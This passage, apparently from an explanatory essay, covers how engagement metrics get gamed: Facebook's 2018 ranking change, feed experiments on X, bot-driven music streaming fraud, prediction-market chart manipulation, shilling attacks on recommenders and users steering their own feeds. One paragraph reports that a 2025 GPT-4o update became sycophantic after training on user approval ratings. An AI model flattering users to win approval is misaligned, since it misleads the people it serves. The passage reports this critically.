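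Peretti had a commercial interest in complaining, because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018. But Facebook's own data supported part of his complaint. According to Metz, an internal memo from November 2018 found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments. The same was true of 13 other popular publishers and domains. This is a correlation, and a divisive subject could produce both the clicks and the comments. The memo's author still concluded that some publishers would maximise profit at their audience's expense.

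Political parties described a similar pressure. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the ranking change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement and that they felt trapped in negative campaigning. The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions towards those that did better on Facebook.

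These accounts are good evidence that campaign staff noticed an incentive and believed they were responding to it, but weaker evidence of how much political posts changed. The 80% figure is one team's estimate of its own output, and parties may prefer to blame an algorithm for a strategy they would have chosen anyway. Hagey and Horwitz also cite research by Constella Intelligence, a digital risk firm, which found that insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics rose by 43% over 15 months. That period began after clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before the ranking change, so the conflict could explain much of the increase.

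This behaviour fits the definition of gaming because comments were supposed to indicate meaningful contact between people, and the parties obtained more comments without providing more of that contact. Real people wrote the comments, so the tactic needed no bots or bought engagement. Cruder methods also worked. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in the Washington Post report *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, found that a comment consisting only of "yes" or a full stop had counted for 15 times as much as a like.

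### The fixes that Facebook adopted and rejected

The change achieved some of what the company wanted. In tests in August 2018, users spent less time on the platform, but comments were falling more slowly and the number of daily users had mostly improved. But many users Facebook surveyed that summer thought the quality of their feeds had declined, and by early 2019 the ranking team had concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased the number of visits.

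Facebook staff proposed several fixes. In April 2019, a data scientist suggested limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who neither know nor follow the original author. Staff later focused on "downstream MSI", the part of the ranking that promoted posts predicted to draw comments and shares further along a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing this component for political and health information helped limit false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

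Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending the change to other subjects. According to her April 2020 memo, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but would not launch it if it came with a material loss of MSI. Facebook was by then judging remedies by a metric that was itself a suspected source of the problem. Any fix that prevented angry exchanges would reduce comments and so count as a loss.

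Merrill and Oremus describe a similar dispute over emoji reactions. Facebook began giving reactions five times the weight of a like in 2017 and reduced this to four times in 2018. In 2019, its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on posts with political misinformation, toxic language or false health claims. A proposal to reduce the value of several reactions failed at the last minute that year. In 2020, the company reduced all reactions to 1.5 points, and that autumn it set "angry" to zero, raised "love" and "sad" to 2, and stopped counting single-character comments.

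The company's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing or violent content after Facebook changed the angry emoji's weight, while their activity stayed the same. Facebook changed other weights at about the same time, so the emoji change may not explain all of the improvement. The result is still evidence against the assumption that every such repair must reduce engagement.

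The magazine Reason objected to the focus on anger, pointing out that "love" had the same extra weight and was about 25 times as common. Weekly counts in a 2020 document match that ratio, with 429 million angry reactions, 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. At five points for a reaction and one for a like, anger would account for about 2% of the points from these three signals. That share can still matter on a political page, where anger may be the main response. But the totals, like the parking example, suggest that critics should look at comments and reshares before emoji.

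Demoting bad posts did not reliably offset the problem. In 2019, a data scientist found that ranking scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but some reached a billion, and halving such a score still left the post at the top of the feed.

Facebook replied publicly that a ranking change is not the source of the world's divisions, and that divisions in the United States had been growing for decades. In a statement to Fox Business, reported in *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, it added that research shows contact with friends and family on the platform is better for well-being than the alternative. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation in some way and that a company team works to limit this. The argument about long-standing divisions answers the broad charge that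 Facebook caused polarisation, but does not address the narrower claim that the new weights changed what publishers and parties posted.

In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political content. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) examines what happened to news pages afterward. It notes that reactions to news could also fall because publishers post less or users turn to other content, so a study has to account for both before attributing the fall to ranking.

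### Local parties in the United States

An outside study shows how difficult it is to identify the effect of a ranking change without access to the system. *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties* (Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah, 2022) compares responses to the Facebook pages of more than a thousand local parties. In the first half of 2018, users shared posts by local Democratic parties 222,297 times and posts by local Republican parties 150,862 times. A year later, the figures were 800,659 and 1,684,586. Shares had more than tripled for the Democrats and grown about elevenfold for the Republicans, even though the Democrats posted more often.

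A statistical model that estimates when a series changed placed the break near the end of 2018. The researchers found no similar break on Twitter, which makes a general surge of Republican enthusiasm a less likely explanation, though enthusiasm could still have taken different forms on the two sites.

Reuning and colleagues conclude only that it "seems possible" that the ranking change caused the difference. Reuning told Kissell (2022), in *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility*, that they could not identify the cause directly because Facebook does not disclose its algorithm. Meta, Facebook's parent company, dismissed the explanation as implausible. In a statement included in Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, Meta argued that MSI reduced the visibility of public pages and that the trends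 coincided with a divisive election season.

The delay between January and late 2018 does not fit well with the idea that the new weights immediately favoured one party. Pages may have learned gradually what worked, but the November elections or a later adjustment to the ranking could also explain the delay. Share counts alone cannot show whether pages adapted, because they measure how people responded and not what the parties wrote. A study of adaptation would also have to classify posts from before and after the change.

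### What engagement ranking shows to readers

Experiments on Twitter (now X) can test part of the wider claim that ranking by engagement promotes hostile material. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected two lists of tweets for each of 806 American users in February 2023: the first ten that Twitter's ranking had selected, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users then judged all the tweets, mixed together in random order.

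Tweets selected by the ranking expressed more anger than those in the chronological list, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of the usual spread in the chronological list). Among political tweets, the difference was 0.75. The selected tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24, and readers felt worse about that side after reading them, by 0.17. Users had chosen which accounts to follow, but that choice alone cannot explain the difference.

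Milli and colleagues also asked whether people wanted to see tweets like these. Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones. Twitter's own tests had found that its ranking increased the time people spent on the site. Engagement was therefore a misleading measure of what people wanted from political content in particular.

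Ranking by stated preference also has a drawback. When the researchers reordered the roughly twenty tweets per person according to the users' answers, the top ten contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because tweets from the other political side disappeared. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. The exercise may underestimate what a platform could achieve with its full supply of tweets, because it drew on so few per person, half of them already selected for engagement.

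In a more recent experiment on people's views, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved an index of political attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, those who switched were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably. The switch did not significantly affect party identification or affective polarisation, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other.

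Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. The proposed explanation is that the ranked feed leads people to follow conservative activist accounts, which they keep following after the switch. The two groups also differed from the start, since only 24% of participants had chosen the chronological feed over the default, and this difference could account for part of the asymmetry. If the proposed explanation is right, audits like that of Milli and colleagues cannot treat a chronological feed as free of the algorithm's influence when the algorithm helped to choose the accounts in it.

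Other researchers have changed the ranking itself. In an experiment on X published in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues moved polarising posts down the feed for ten days. This narrowed the gap in feelings towards the two parties by 2.1 degrees on a 100-point scale, according to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). Stray and colleagues tested five alternative rankings on X, Facebook and Reddit over six months around the 2024 US election, using a browser extension that reordered, replaced or added posts for some of the 9,386 participants. One version favoured constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, while another inserted news from credible outlets of differing political leanings.

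Averaged over all five rankings, the gap in feelings shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X, so the less polarising feeds did not always reduce use. Participants also reported somewhat worse experiences, and the study found no effect on well-being or news knowledge. The main result calls for some caution because it is small, only just statistically significant and one of ten outcomes the researchers had planned to test.

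Earlier experiments, run with Meta during the 2020 election, found no effect on political attitudes when chronological feeds replaced the ranked ones on Facebook and Instagram. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president for global affairs, responded that there was little evidence that key features of its platforms alone cause harmful polarisation (Fortune, 2023). The results on X make a general claim of that kind harder to defend, although X is a different platform and most of the results come from later years.

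All these experiments measure what happens to readers when their feeds change, not how producers adapt. If an experiment gives a few thousand people a calmer feed, a Polish party still writes for the millions with the ordinary one, so both groups in the experiment see posts written under the old incentives. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, partly because creators would respond, but their design cannot test this.

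A better test would change the ranking in entire countries at different times and compare what political parties posted. Facebook came close to having the data for this. By September 2018, it was using a different balance of MSI and recommended video in 11 countries. But it had chosen those countries for business reasons, so they may have differed from the others in ways that also affected political posts.

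### Paid protest videos and a flattering chatbot

The parties that adapted to Facebook's change wanted votes, but producers may respond to a ranking without caring about politics. In *How to Get Paid to Polarize on TikTok* (Hendrix, 2026), two staff members of the Spanish fact-checking foundation Maldita describe an investigation of AI-generated videos of protests that never happened. In about two months, the investigators found 550 accounts with more than 5,000 such videos, focused on 18 countries. People running the accounts told them that they had no particular interest in protests and had found that TikTok's algorithm rewarded this material. They wanted enough followers to qualify for TikTok's payments to creators, or to sell the accounts.

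Some left the AI watermark visible, which suggests that the business did not depend on deceiving every viewer. Many people ran several accounts, so the number of accounts doesn't show how many people were involved. Maldita searched specifically for protest videos, so its collection cannot show how much of TikTok's payments go to this kind of content.

A related problem appeared in a chatbot, where no outside producers were involved. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it, because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI (2025) explained that it had trained the update with a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and training on their approval can make such answers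 more common.

OpenAI believed that the use of ratings and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, but it did not isolate the effect of the ratings. The company's tests before release looked favourable, and a small number of users in a trial seemed to like the new model, though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. As with MSI, a measure of immediate approval failed to reveal a fault that people could recognise when they thought about the product as a whole.

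### Risk assessments under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act now requires the largest platforms to examine such risks themselves. Under Article 34, services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess systemic risks every year and before introducing a function likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include harm to elections, public debate, fundamental rights, minors and mental well-being. Services must consider how the design of their recommender systems influences these risks, and how fake accounts, automated activity or other deliberate manipulation could do so.

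Article 35 requires companies to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they identify, which can include testing and adapting the recommender. A company would probably have to assess the risks of a new ranking objective on the scale of MSI before launching it. The law does not prescribe a ranking formula, so much depends on whether the European Commission accepts a company's own account of its risks. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

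One early case concerned TikTok Lite, a version of the app launched in France and Spain in 2024 that rewarded users with points for activities such as watching videos, liking posts and following creators. The Commission opened proceedings because TikTok had introduced the programme without assessing its risks, and in August 2024 it made TikTok's promise to withdraw the programme from the EU legally binding. That December, it opened another case, this one about the Romanian presidential election, including the possible manipulation of TikTok's recommender by coordinated or automated accounts.

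The Commission issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, charging X €120 million for misleading verification badges, a deficient advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data. The fine did not rest on Article 34 or 35. In February 2026, the Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok had breached the Act through addictive design, including endless scrolling, autoplay and its highly personalised recommender. A preliminary finding does not establish a breach, and the company can respond to it.

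## Fake plays on music streaming services

On a music streaming service, a bot account can play a song with nobody listening, and the service still logs a play. The Polish and Spanish parties that adapted to Facebook's ranking, by contrast, had to provoke real people into commenting. Two American cases show what fake plays can be worth. Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, collected royalties on billions of them, spread over hundreds of thousands of songs. In the other case, someone still unknown added about half a million fake plays to one song in a day, while traders had bets on whether it would top a chart.

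### How a shared pool pays for plays

Smith ran his scheme from 2017 to 2024 on Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon Music and YouTube Music. According to WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026), he enlisted people in the United States and abroad to register thousands of accounts under false names. He paid for the accounts with debit cards he had obtained under false pretences from a company that normally supplies them to businesses for their employees. Software then played his songs around the clock.

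The incentive to fake plays comes from how services divide their revenue. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did this man outstream Taylor Swift on YouTube Music?* explains that they pay royalties from a shared pool, and each track's share of the pool equals its share of all plays. Suppose a service has $1 million to distribute for a month with 200 million genuine plays. Each play earns half a cent, so a musician with a million plays gets $5,000. If a fraudster adds 2 million fake plays, the same $1 million is divided among 202 million plays. The fraudster collects about $9,900, and the musician's payment falls to about $4,950.

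A subscription buys unlimited listening at a fixed price. At half a cent per play, a person who plays 600 songs a month directs $3 to musicians. A bot that plays 600 songs a day directs $90 a month, far more than a subscription costs, and the difference comes out of other subscribers' fees. Family plans make each account even cheaper. If the service instead divided each subscriber's fee only among the musicians that subscriber played, a bot account could never earn back more than its own fee.

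The 2024 indictment includes Smith's estimate of what the scheme could earn. He had 1,040 bot accounts and expected each to play about 636 songs a day, or one every two and a quarter minutes, day and night. Together they would play 661,440 songs a day, which at half a cent per play would bring in about $3,300 a day, or $1.2 million a year.

The estimate was close. The court ordered Smith to forfeit $8,091,843.64, or a little under $1.2 million for each year of the scheme, though he later ran as many as 10,000 accounts at once. His total royalties are less certain. The original charges put them at more than $10 million, and Your EDM's *US Musician Jailed for 18 Months Over $8 Million AI Streaming Fraud* (2026) reports that prosecutors estimated he earned over $14 million, more than $8 million of it fraudulently.

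### Why Smith needed so many songs

Streaming services look for songs whose plays rise abruptly. If Smith had divided 661,440 daily plates among ten songs, each song, by an unknown artist, would have had about 66,000 plays a day. Divided among 200,000 songs, the same plays come to about three a day per song. In October 2018 he wrote to associates that they needed "a TON of content with small amounts of Streams".

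No musician could record that much, so from about 2018 Smith worked with the head of an AI music company, who at one point sent him thousands of songs a week. ARY News' *Man arrested for creating fake AI music and making $10M* reports that the songs' file names were random strings of letters and digits. Smith gave the songs titles such as "Zygotes" and "Zyme Bedewing" and credited them to invented artists, including "Calorie Event" and "Calypso Xored".

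Smith spread the fake plays across a great many obscure songs, so a check on single tracks could easily miss them because each song's audience looked modest. The fake plays would have been much easier to detect by checking total plays per account or per payee. In April 2023, Smith's catalogue received 80.9 million plays through YouTube Music family plans, almost nine times as many as Taylor Swift's entire catalogue received on the same plans.

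Smith denied any fraud when prosecutors charged him. In March 2026 he pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which carries a maximum of five years in prison. Vice's *North Carolina Man Must Pay Back the Millions He Acquired* (2026) reported at the time of the plea that his sentencing was scheduled for July 29. Judge John G. Koeltl instead sentenced him on October 6 to 18 months in prison and two years of supervised release, in addition to the forfeiture. Prosecutors had asked for at least 46 months, and the US Probation Office had recommended 24.

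Smith's lawyers asked for probation, arguing that the harm to any one artist was negligible. The Music Fights Fraud Alliance, an industry group, told the court that each fake play had diluted the value of every legitimate one. Both statements can be true. In the example above, the musician with a million plays loses about $50 and would never notice, while all musicians together lose $9,900. Spreading the loss across so many musicians also makes the fraud hard to discover, because no victim loses enough to investigate.

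A fraudster today would not need a business partner to generate a catalogue, as Smith did. The French streaming service Deezer said in January 2026 that it was receiving about 60,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 39% of all uploads, and that up to 85% of the plays on such tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. Deezer produced these figures with its own detection software, which it also offers to other businesses. The figures cover only one service, and they do not show that most fake plays go to AI-generated music, because people can also buy plays for ordinary songs, as the second case shows.

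### One day at the top of the chart

"Earrings", by the American singer Malcolm Todd, had been in the top five of Spotify's daily US chart for weeks. On June 29, 2026, its US plays rose by about 70% from the previous day, and it reached number one for the first time. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 plays that it judged artificial, enough to drop the song to fourth place. If nearly all of the increase was fake, "Earrings" was getting about 750,000 genuine US plays a day.

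The motive may have been betting. Users could bet on the song on Kalshi, a prediction market where people stake money on future events and which is supervised by a federal regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify slashes streams of hit after suspicious Kalshi activity* (2026) puts trading in the relevant market at about $3 million. Royalties do not explain the fake plays, because half a million plays at half a cent each would earn only about $2,500, and Spotify states that it does not pay royalties on manipulated plays.

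Press reports described this market as a bet on the most-streamed song of June, but Garbage Day's *Spotify And Kalshi Are Fighting Over Whether Malcolm Todd Has Fans* gives its title as "Who will have a #1 song on Spotify USA in June?" A market on that question is easier to manipulate, because a song only has to reach number one for a single day instead of beating its rivals over thirty days of plays. A song already in the top five would have to rise at most four places.

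Citing the Financial Times, PYMNTS's *Kalshi Probes Trading Spike After Spotify Detects Song Chart Manipulation* reports that traders gave "Earrings" only about a 2.5% chance in the week before that day, and that people who bet on it that week made about 20 times their stake. A $5,000 stake would have returned about $100,000. At the rate Smith expected from his bots, about 820 accounts could have produced all the fake plays in a day, although accounts that each played one song 636 times would be easy to spot. At ten plays per account, the same total would take more than 52,000 accounts.

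### The trader who noticed

Caleb Davies, a trader who follows music charts and has made more than $1 million on prediction markets, was the first person to raise the alarm publicly. He had bet against several songs that seemed to have no chance. In *‘The Whistleblower’ Explains*, Davies (2026) says he first became suspicious the weekend before, because of two other songs, Olivia Dean's "Man I Need" and Drake's "Janice STFU". Plays normally fall from Saturday to Sunday. That weekend, they fell for 195 of the roughly 200 songs on both days' charts, stayed flat for one and rose for four. Two of the four were small new releases. The other two were the songs by Dean and Drake, and all of their additional plays came from the United States, whose chart decided the bets.

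Davies sent this evidence to Spotify and Kalshi and asked Kalshi to delay payment until someone had investigated. Neither song won. When "Earrings" won because of another surge confined to the United States, he wrote to Kalshi again. By his account, the company's head of enforcement, Robert DeNault, replied about six hours later that only Spotify could verify the numbers and that others had suggested plausible reasons they might be genuine. Kalshi paid out within minutes of that reply. Spotify removed 523,000 plays the next day.

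Davies also calculated that the jump was an "11.24 sigma" event with a chance of about 1 in 77 octillion, a figure that many reports repeated. The calculation assumes that daily changes in plays follow a normal distribution, in which extreme values are almost impossible. But plays sometimes jump overnight, for instance after a song features in a television scene or a viral video, so a large jump is far more likely than Davies calculated. The geography of the jump is better evidence, because a viral video would probably have raised plays in Canada and Britain as well, whereas someone betting on a US chart has no reason to pay for plays in those countries.

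Davies has a stake in the dispute, since he lost $4,500 on "Earrings" and wants Kalshi to repay the traders who lost. His argument about timing is still persuasive, because if only Spotify could verify the plays, Kalshi had a reason to ask Spotify before paying. He says Kalshi had taken three days to pay out on one song earlier in June and over a week on another, so it had no fixed deadline. A general policy would be harder to write, because if an exchange postponed payment whenever a losing trader complained, any loser could delay the winners' payouts. The exchange would need to decide in advance what evidence justifies a delay.

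### What remains unproven

Spotify confirmed that the plays were artificial. Consequence's *Kalshi Trader Accuses Others of Manipulating Spotify Charts With Fake Streams* notes that the claim that Kalshi traders arranged them is an accusation, and press reports say that nothing suggests Todd or his team took part. Davies points out that the value of unsettled bets on "Earrings", called open interest, rose from $2,000 to more than $70,000 in the days before the surge, while bets on other songs with poor prospects did not increase. This suggests that somebody expected the result. But DeNault had told Davies that Kalshi saw no evidence of traders benefiting suspiciously, and outsiders cannot check because Kalshi does not publish who made each trade.

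Davies found a suspicious account on Polymarket, a rival exchange whose trades are public. It held large positions on Dean and Drake, and the same username had once advertised a service for boosting plays. The account's trades don't link it to "Earrings", because Polymarket offered no bet on the song. Someone else may have bought the plays for "Earrings", or the same person may have bought them and had an account on Kalshi.

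Kalshi said it was investigating but has not published a finding on this case, though it does publish findings on others. Its *Notice of Settlement of Disciplinary Action* (2026), effective August 28, permanently suspended George Santos, a former US congressman, and imposed a penalty of $71,356. Kalshi had found reasonable cause to believe that he traded on whether he would attend the State of the Union address and made misleading statements to move the price. That case was simpler because the person who could influence the outcome was the subject of the bet. In the "Earrings" case, Kalshi would have to match its trading records to bot accounts that only Spotify can see.

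The CFTC is also investigating whether Kalshi properly notified it of dozens of proposed contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's CFTC Probes Kalshi and Polymarket While Defending Prediction Markets* (November 2026). As reported, the inquiry has no connection with "Earrings". Exchanges can introduce a contract without waiting for approval if they certify that it meets the rules, including safeguards against manipulation. Such a certification is doubtful when the contract depends on a chart that a few hundred thousand fake plays can change for a day.

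Spotify demanded that both exchanges remove its logo, and a source at the company told The Hollywood Reporter that Spotify would add checks before publishing its charts. The timing of these checks matters more than their accuracy, because a correction made after a market has paid out protects royalties but not the traders who lost. Accounts differ on whether Spotify corrected the June 29 chart or only the song's cumulative total.

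### Whether false popularity becomes real

Fake plays can in principle attract genuine ones, as in the example of the two equally good songs. Evidence that this happens in practice comes mostly from outside music.

The cleanest measurement comes from the experiment with artificial votes on comments. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports that a single false upvote made the first person to see a comment 32% more likely to upvote it. After five months, these comments had scores 25% higher on average than untouched ones. Readers followed the false vote on politics and business, but the study found no such herding on economics or general news. The result may not carry over to music, because voting on a comment takes less effort than listening to a song, and the Music Lab's download counts affected only which songs people tried.

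Aguiar and Waldfogel (2021), in *Platforms, Power, and Promotion*, estimate that a place on Today's Top Hits, a Spotify playlist with 18.5 million followers at the time, added almost 20 million plays to a song, worth between $116,000 and $163,000. Spotify's staff choose the songs for this playlist, so the estimate shows what a fraudster could gain by misleading them with false play counts. The chance of misleading them is harder to establish, and the study does not show that false counts do so.

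He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) come closer to a complete case in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, which follows products whose sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. A recruit typically buys the product on Amazon, posts a five-star review and receives a refund from the seller. Ratings and the number of reviews rose considerably after sellers began recruiting, but only for a short time.

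The effect on genuine sales is harder to measure because each recruited reviewer also buys the product, which improves its sales rank even if no ordinary shopper reads the reviews. The researchers therefore used a brief period when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual, and concluded that manipulated ratings have a large causal effect on sales. Once sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose significantly, especially for new products. The fake reviews had attracted real customers, many of whom were disappointed and said so in their own reviews, which partly corrected the inflated ratings. Music services get less of this correction because listeners who dislike a song usually skip it without complaining publicly.

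Smith did not need real listeners and was better off without them. His accounts produced every play he was paid for, and a real listener was worth only half a cent to him and brought some risk. A song with a growing audience could have appeared in charts and playlists, where editors or fans might have looked for Calorie Event and found no such band.

Smith's bots may also have had little effect on recommendations, though this is an inference from how recommender models usually learn. Many of these models recommend songs that the same people tend to play. If a bot plays almost nothing but Smith's catalogue, the model learns to associate "Zygotes" with "Zyme Bedewing", but not to associate either song with what real subscribers play. The songs would then appear mainly in recommendations to other bots. The fake plays harmed musicians through the royalty pool, but they could have filled a large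 part of the log without changing many people's recommendations.

"Earrings" had little to gain from amplification either. Weeks in the top five had already made the song easy to find, and Spotify deleted the fake plays within about two days. The bet depended only on the song's chart position, so it could pay out even if the fake plays brought no additional listeners.

### Attacks on the recommendations themselves

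Other fraudsters want real people to see a product, so their false data has to overlap with real users' data. Researchers call this profile injection, or a "shilling" attack. Its classic target is collaborative filtering, a method that predicts what a person will like from the behaviour of people with similar histories. The attacker creates accounts whose histories resemble those of ordinary users and adds the same target item to all of them. The model then associates the item with those users' tastes and recommends it to real people who share them. An attacker can also suppress a rival's item by giving it low ratings.

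The effect of fake activity on recommendations depends on the model. In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, Lam and Riedl (2004) tested attacks with fake profiles on a public set of film ratings and found that a method that compares items was harder to manipulate than one that compares users. Later studies of similar attacks on neural networks often report that a small share of fake profiles greatly increases how often the target item is recommended.

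Those success rates may not carry over to live services, partly because live services have far more users. A widely used public data set of film ratings has about 6,000 users, so an attacker needs 60 accounts to control 1% of the total. On a service with 100 million users, 1% is a million accounts, a hundred times as many as Smith ran at his peak. Each account has to pass registration checks and, on a paid service, needs a working means of payment, whereas laboratory experiments usually treat accounts as free.

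Many experiments also assume that the attacker knows the model or has a copy of its training data. The data set is fixed, the model trains on all of it, and the experiment ends when the target enters the recommended lists. A live service may discard suspicious plays before training, combine play histories with other signals, and retrain before the attacker can learn what worked. Its users can also ignore the recommendation. Laboratory results are therefore more useful for comparing models' weaknesses than for predicting how often an attack would succeed on a live service.

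A real attacker has advantages that a single simulated attack lacks, such as time to watch the results and try again. The number of accounts needed also depends on the target. Moving a song from the top five to number one in the United States took about half a million fake plays. If a new song has only 40 genuine plays, a few hundred fake ones would make up most of the data a recommender has about it.

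## Users who train their own recommendations

Ordinary users also give recommenders misleading data. They usually do this without bots or payment, to improve what they see. A listener may skip a song she likes because she doesn't want a week of similar ones. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) call this strategization, which means responding to an item partly to influence later recommendations.

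### A video she likes but swipes past

Suppose Maya comes across a baking video on a short-video app. Watching it would give her 1 unit of enjoyment, but she believes the app would then show her five more baking videos that evening, each 0.3 units less enjoyable than the video it replaces. She would gain 1 unit now and lose 1.5 later, so she swipes past. The enjoyment she gives up by swiping is her manipulation cost, which is whatever a person gives up to move a measured behaviour away from its natural level.

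In the formal version by Cen and colleagues, a naive user chooses the response B to the current item Z that has the highest immediate payoff U(Z, B). A strategic user maximises the expected sum of payoffs over all T items she will see, given her belief about how the algorithm picks them. The two behave identically if T is 1. The strategic user's belief need not be correct, so Maya would swipe past even if the app ignored single views.

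Suppose Maya enjoys baking videos but swipes past one to keep the app from showing her too many. The app records the same swipe it would record for someone bored by baking. If its model treats skipped videos as disliked, the app will show her less baking than she wanted, and perhaps also show less to people with similar histories who would have enjoyed it. If she read that the app counted only likes, she would watch the video but not press like. Her recorded behavior would change even though her taste had not, so data collected under one algorithm may not predict how people behave under the next.

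### The music-player experiment

A platform can't easily find this behaviour in its own logs, because a new algorithm changes both what people hear and how they respond. Cen and colleagues built a music player that always chose songs at random, and varied only what they told people about it. They recruited 750 participants online and analysed data from 657, after excluding those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme values. Each participant had two five-minute listening sessions.

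At the start, the researchers told half the participants that the system would analyse their behaviour and then recommend music to them. They told the others that the study was about the general population's taste. Before the second session, they told one randomly chosen group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes. They told another group that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the remaining participants no such information.

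Participants who had heard about likes and dislikes liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 among those who had heard about listening time. The uninformed group fell about midway between the two. Hearing about listening time did not significantly change how long people listened on average. It may have led them to listen longer to some songs and less to others, but that result was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

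The promise of personal recommendations also led to 3.6 more likes and dislikes per person and 3.0 more skips within a song's first five seconds. Participants spent less time on each song, roughly a fifth less if the study used natural logarithms. Cen and colleagues infer that people sampled songs quickly to give the algorithm more feedback, and so spent less time listening to the ones they enjoyed.

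People who were told about likes may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. That explanation works less well for people who were promised recommendations, because they weren't given a behaviour to increase. It also doesn't explain why people who were told about listening time used the like and dislike buttons less, since their instructions never mentioned the buttons.

If, as the researchers propose, people use information about an algorithm to get better recommendations, the information should matter most to those who expect recommendations, but the study found no clear sign of this. The researchers suggest that participants already believed, from services such as Spotify, that likes count most. The experiment compared group averages, so it can't show how many people behaved strategically, and it did not test whether doing so improved anyone's recommendations.

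Users who try to train their recommendations can lead a platform to misread its tests. Suppose a new algorithm raises the number of likes, and the company adopts it because users seem to prefer it. Cen and colleagues point out that users may like the recommendations less and be pressing the button more often to change what they are shown. Asking a sample of users what they want to see, as Milli and colleagues did on Twitter, would help show which explanation is right.

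### What users say they do

After the experiment, the researchers asked participants whether they ever tried to "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them. About 47% described clearly strategic behaviour, 28% did not, and the other answers were unclear. These figures are rough, because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten sessions and the 47% has a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. One participant had given a thumbs-up to a song they hated to hear similar bands. Another kept several YouTube accounts so that links from friends would not affect their recommendations.

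*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) reports a survey of 100 American TikTok users recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Nearly 60% said they acted to influence their future feed. The respondents were older than typical TikTok users, and people who do online tasks may think about algorithms more than most.

Many respondents relied on guesses about which topics the system links. When asked what they would watch to see less make-up content, most chose American football or weightlifting. More than half explained their choices by the gender traditionally associated with each topic. A user who only wants fewer make-up videos may therefore end up with a viewing history that resembles a sports fan's.

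### The cold start as a negotiation

Haupt and colleagues also model the cold start, when a platform knows little about a new user and shows her a varied selection. The platform first commits to a rule that turns viewing histories into recommendations. The user, who knows the rule, then chooses what to watch both for entertainment and to signal what she wants to see later.

In one version of their example, everyone likes 90% of mainstream videos. The majority also likes all videos in a genre of its own, the minority likes 90% of a niche genre, and neither group likes the other's genre. The cold start is so short that a user who accepted every video would watch one on average. The platform then recommends one genre to each user, and this later period counts twice as much as the cold start. The platform assigns users to the majority if their history contains mainstream videos but no niche ones.

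A minority user who watches the mainstream videos she likes can expect 0.30 units of enjoyment from them. But she has a 19% chance of watching at least one mainstream video and no niche video, in which case she would get the majority's genre and lose 1.8 units of later enjoyment. Her expected loss is therefore 0.35 units, so she does slightly better by avoiding all mainstream videos, even though she likes nearly all of them.

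If all minority users avoid mainstream videos, the platform learns that minority users never watch them, and anyone who does watch one looks even more like a member of the majority. Haupt and colleagues prove that, with two groups, each member of a group that distorts its viewing would be at least as well off if the whole group watched honestly. However, no member has a reason to switch to honest viewing while the others keep distorting theirs.

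They also argue that minority users will watch niche videos they dislike, to strengthen the signal. Some survey respondents describe doing this, but the example doesn't support the claim, because a user who avoids all other videos gets niche recommendations anyway. The model also assumes that users know the rule, which is optimistic given how much the respondents relied on guesswork.

### Fans who place a song in playlists

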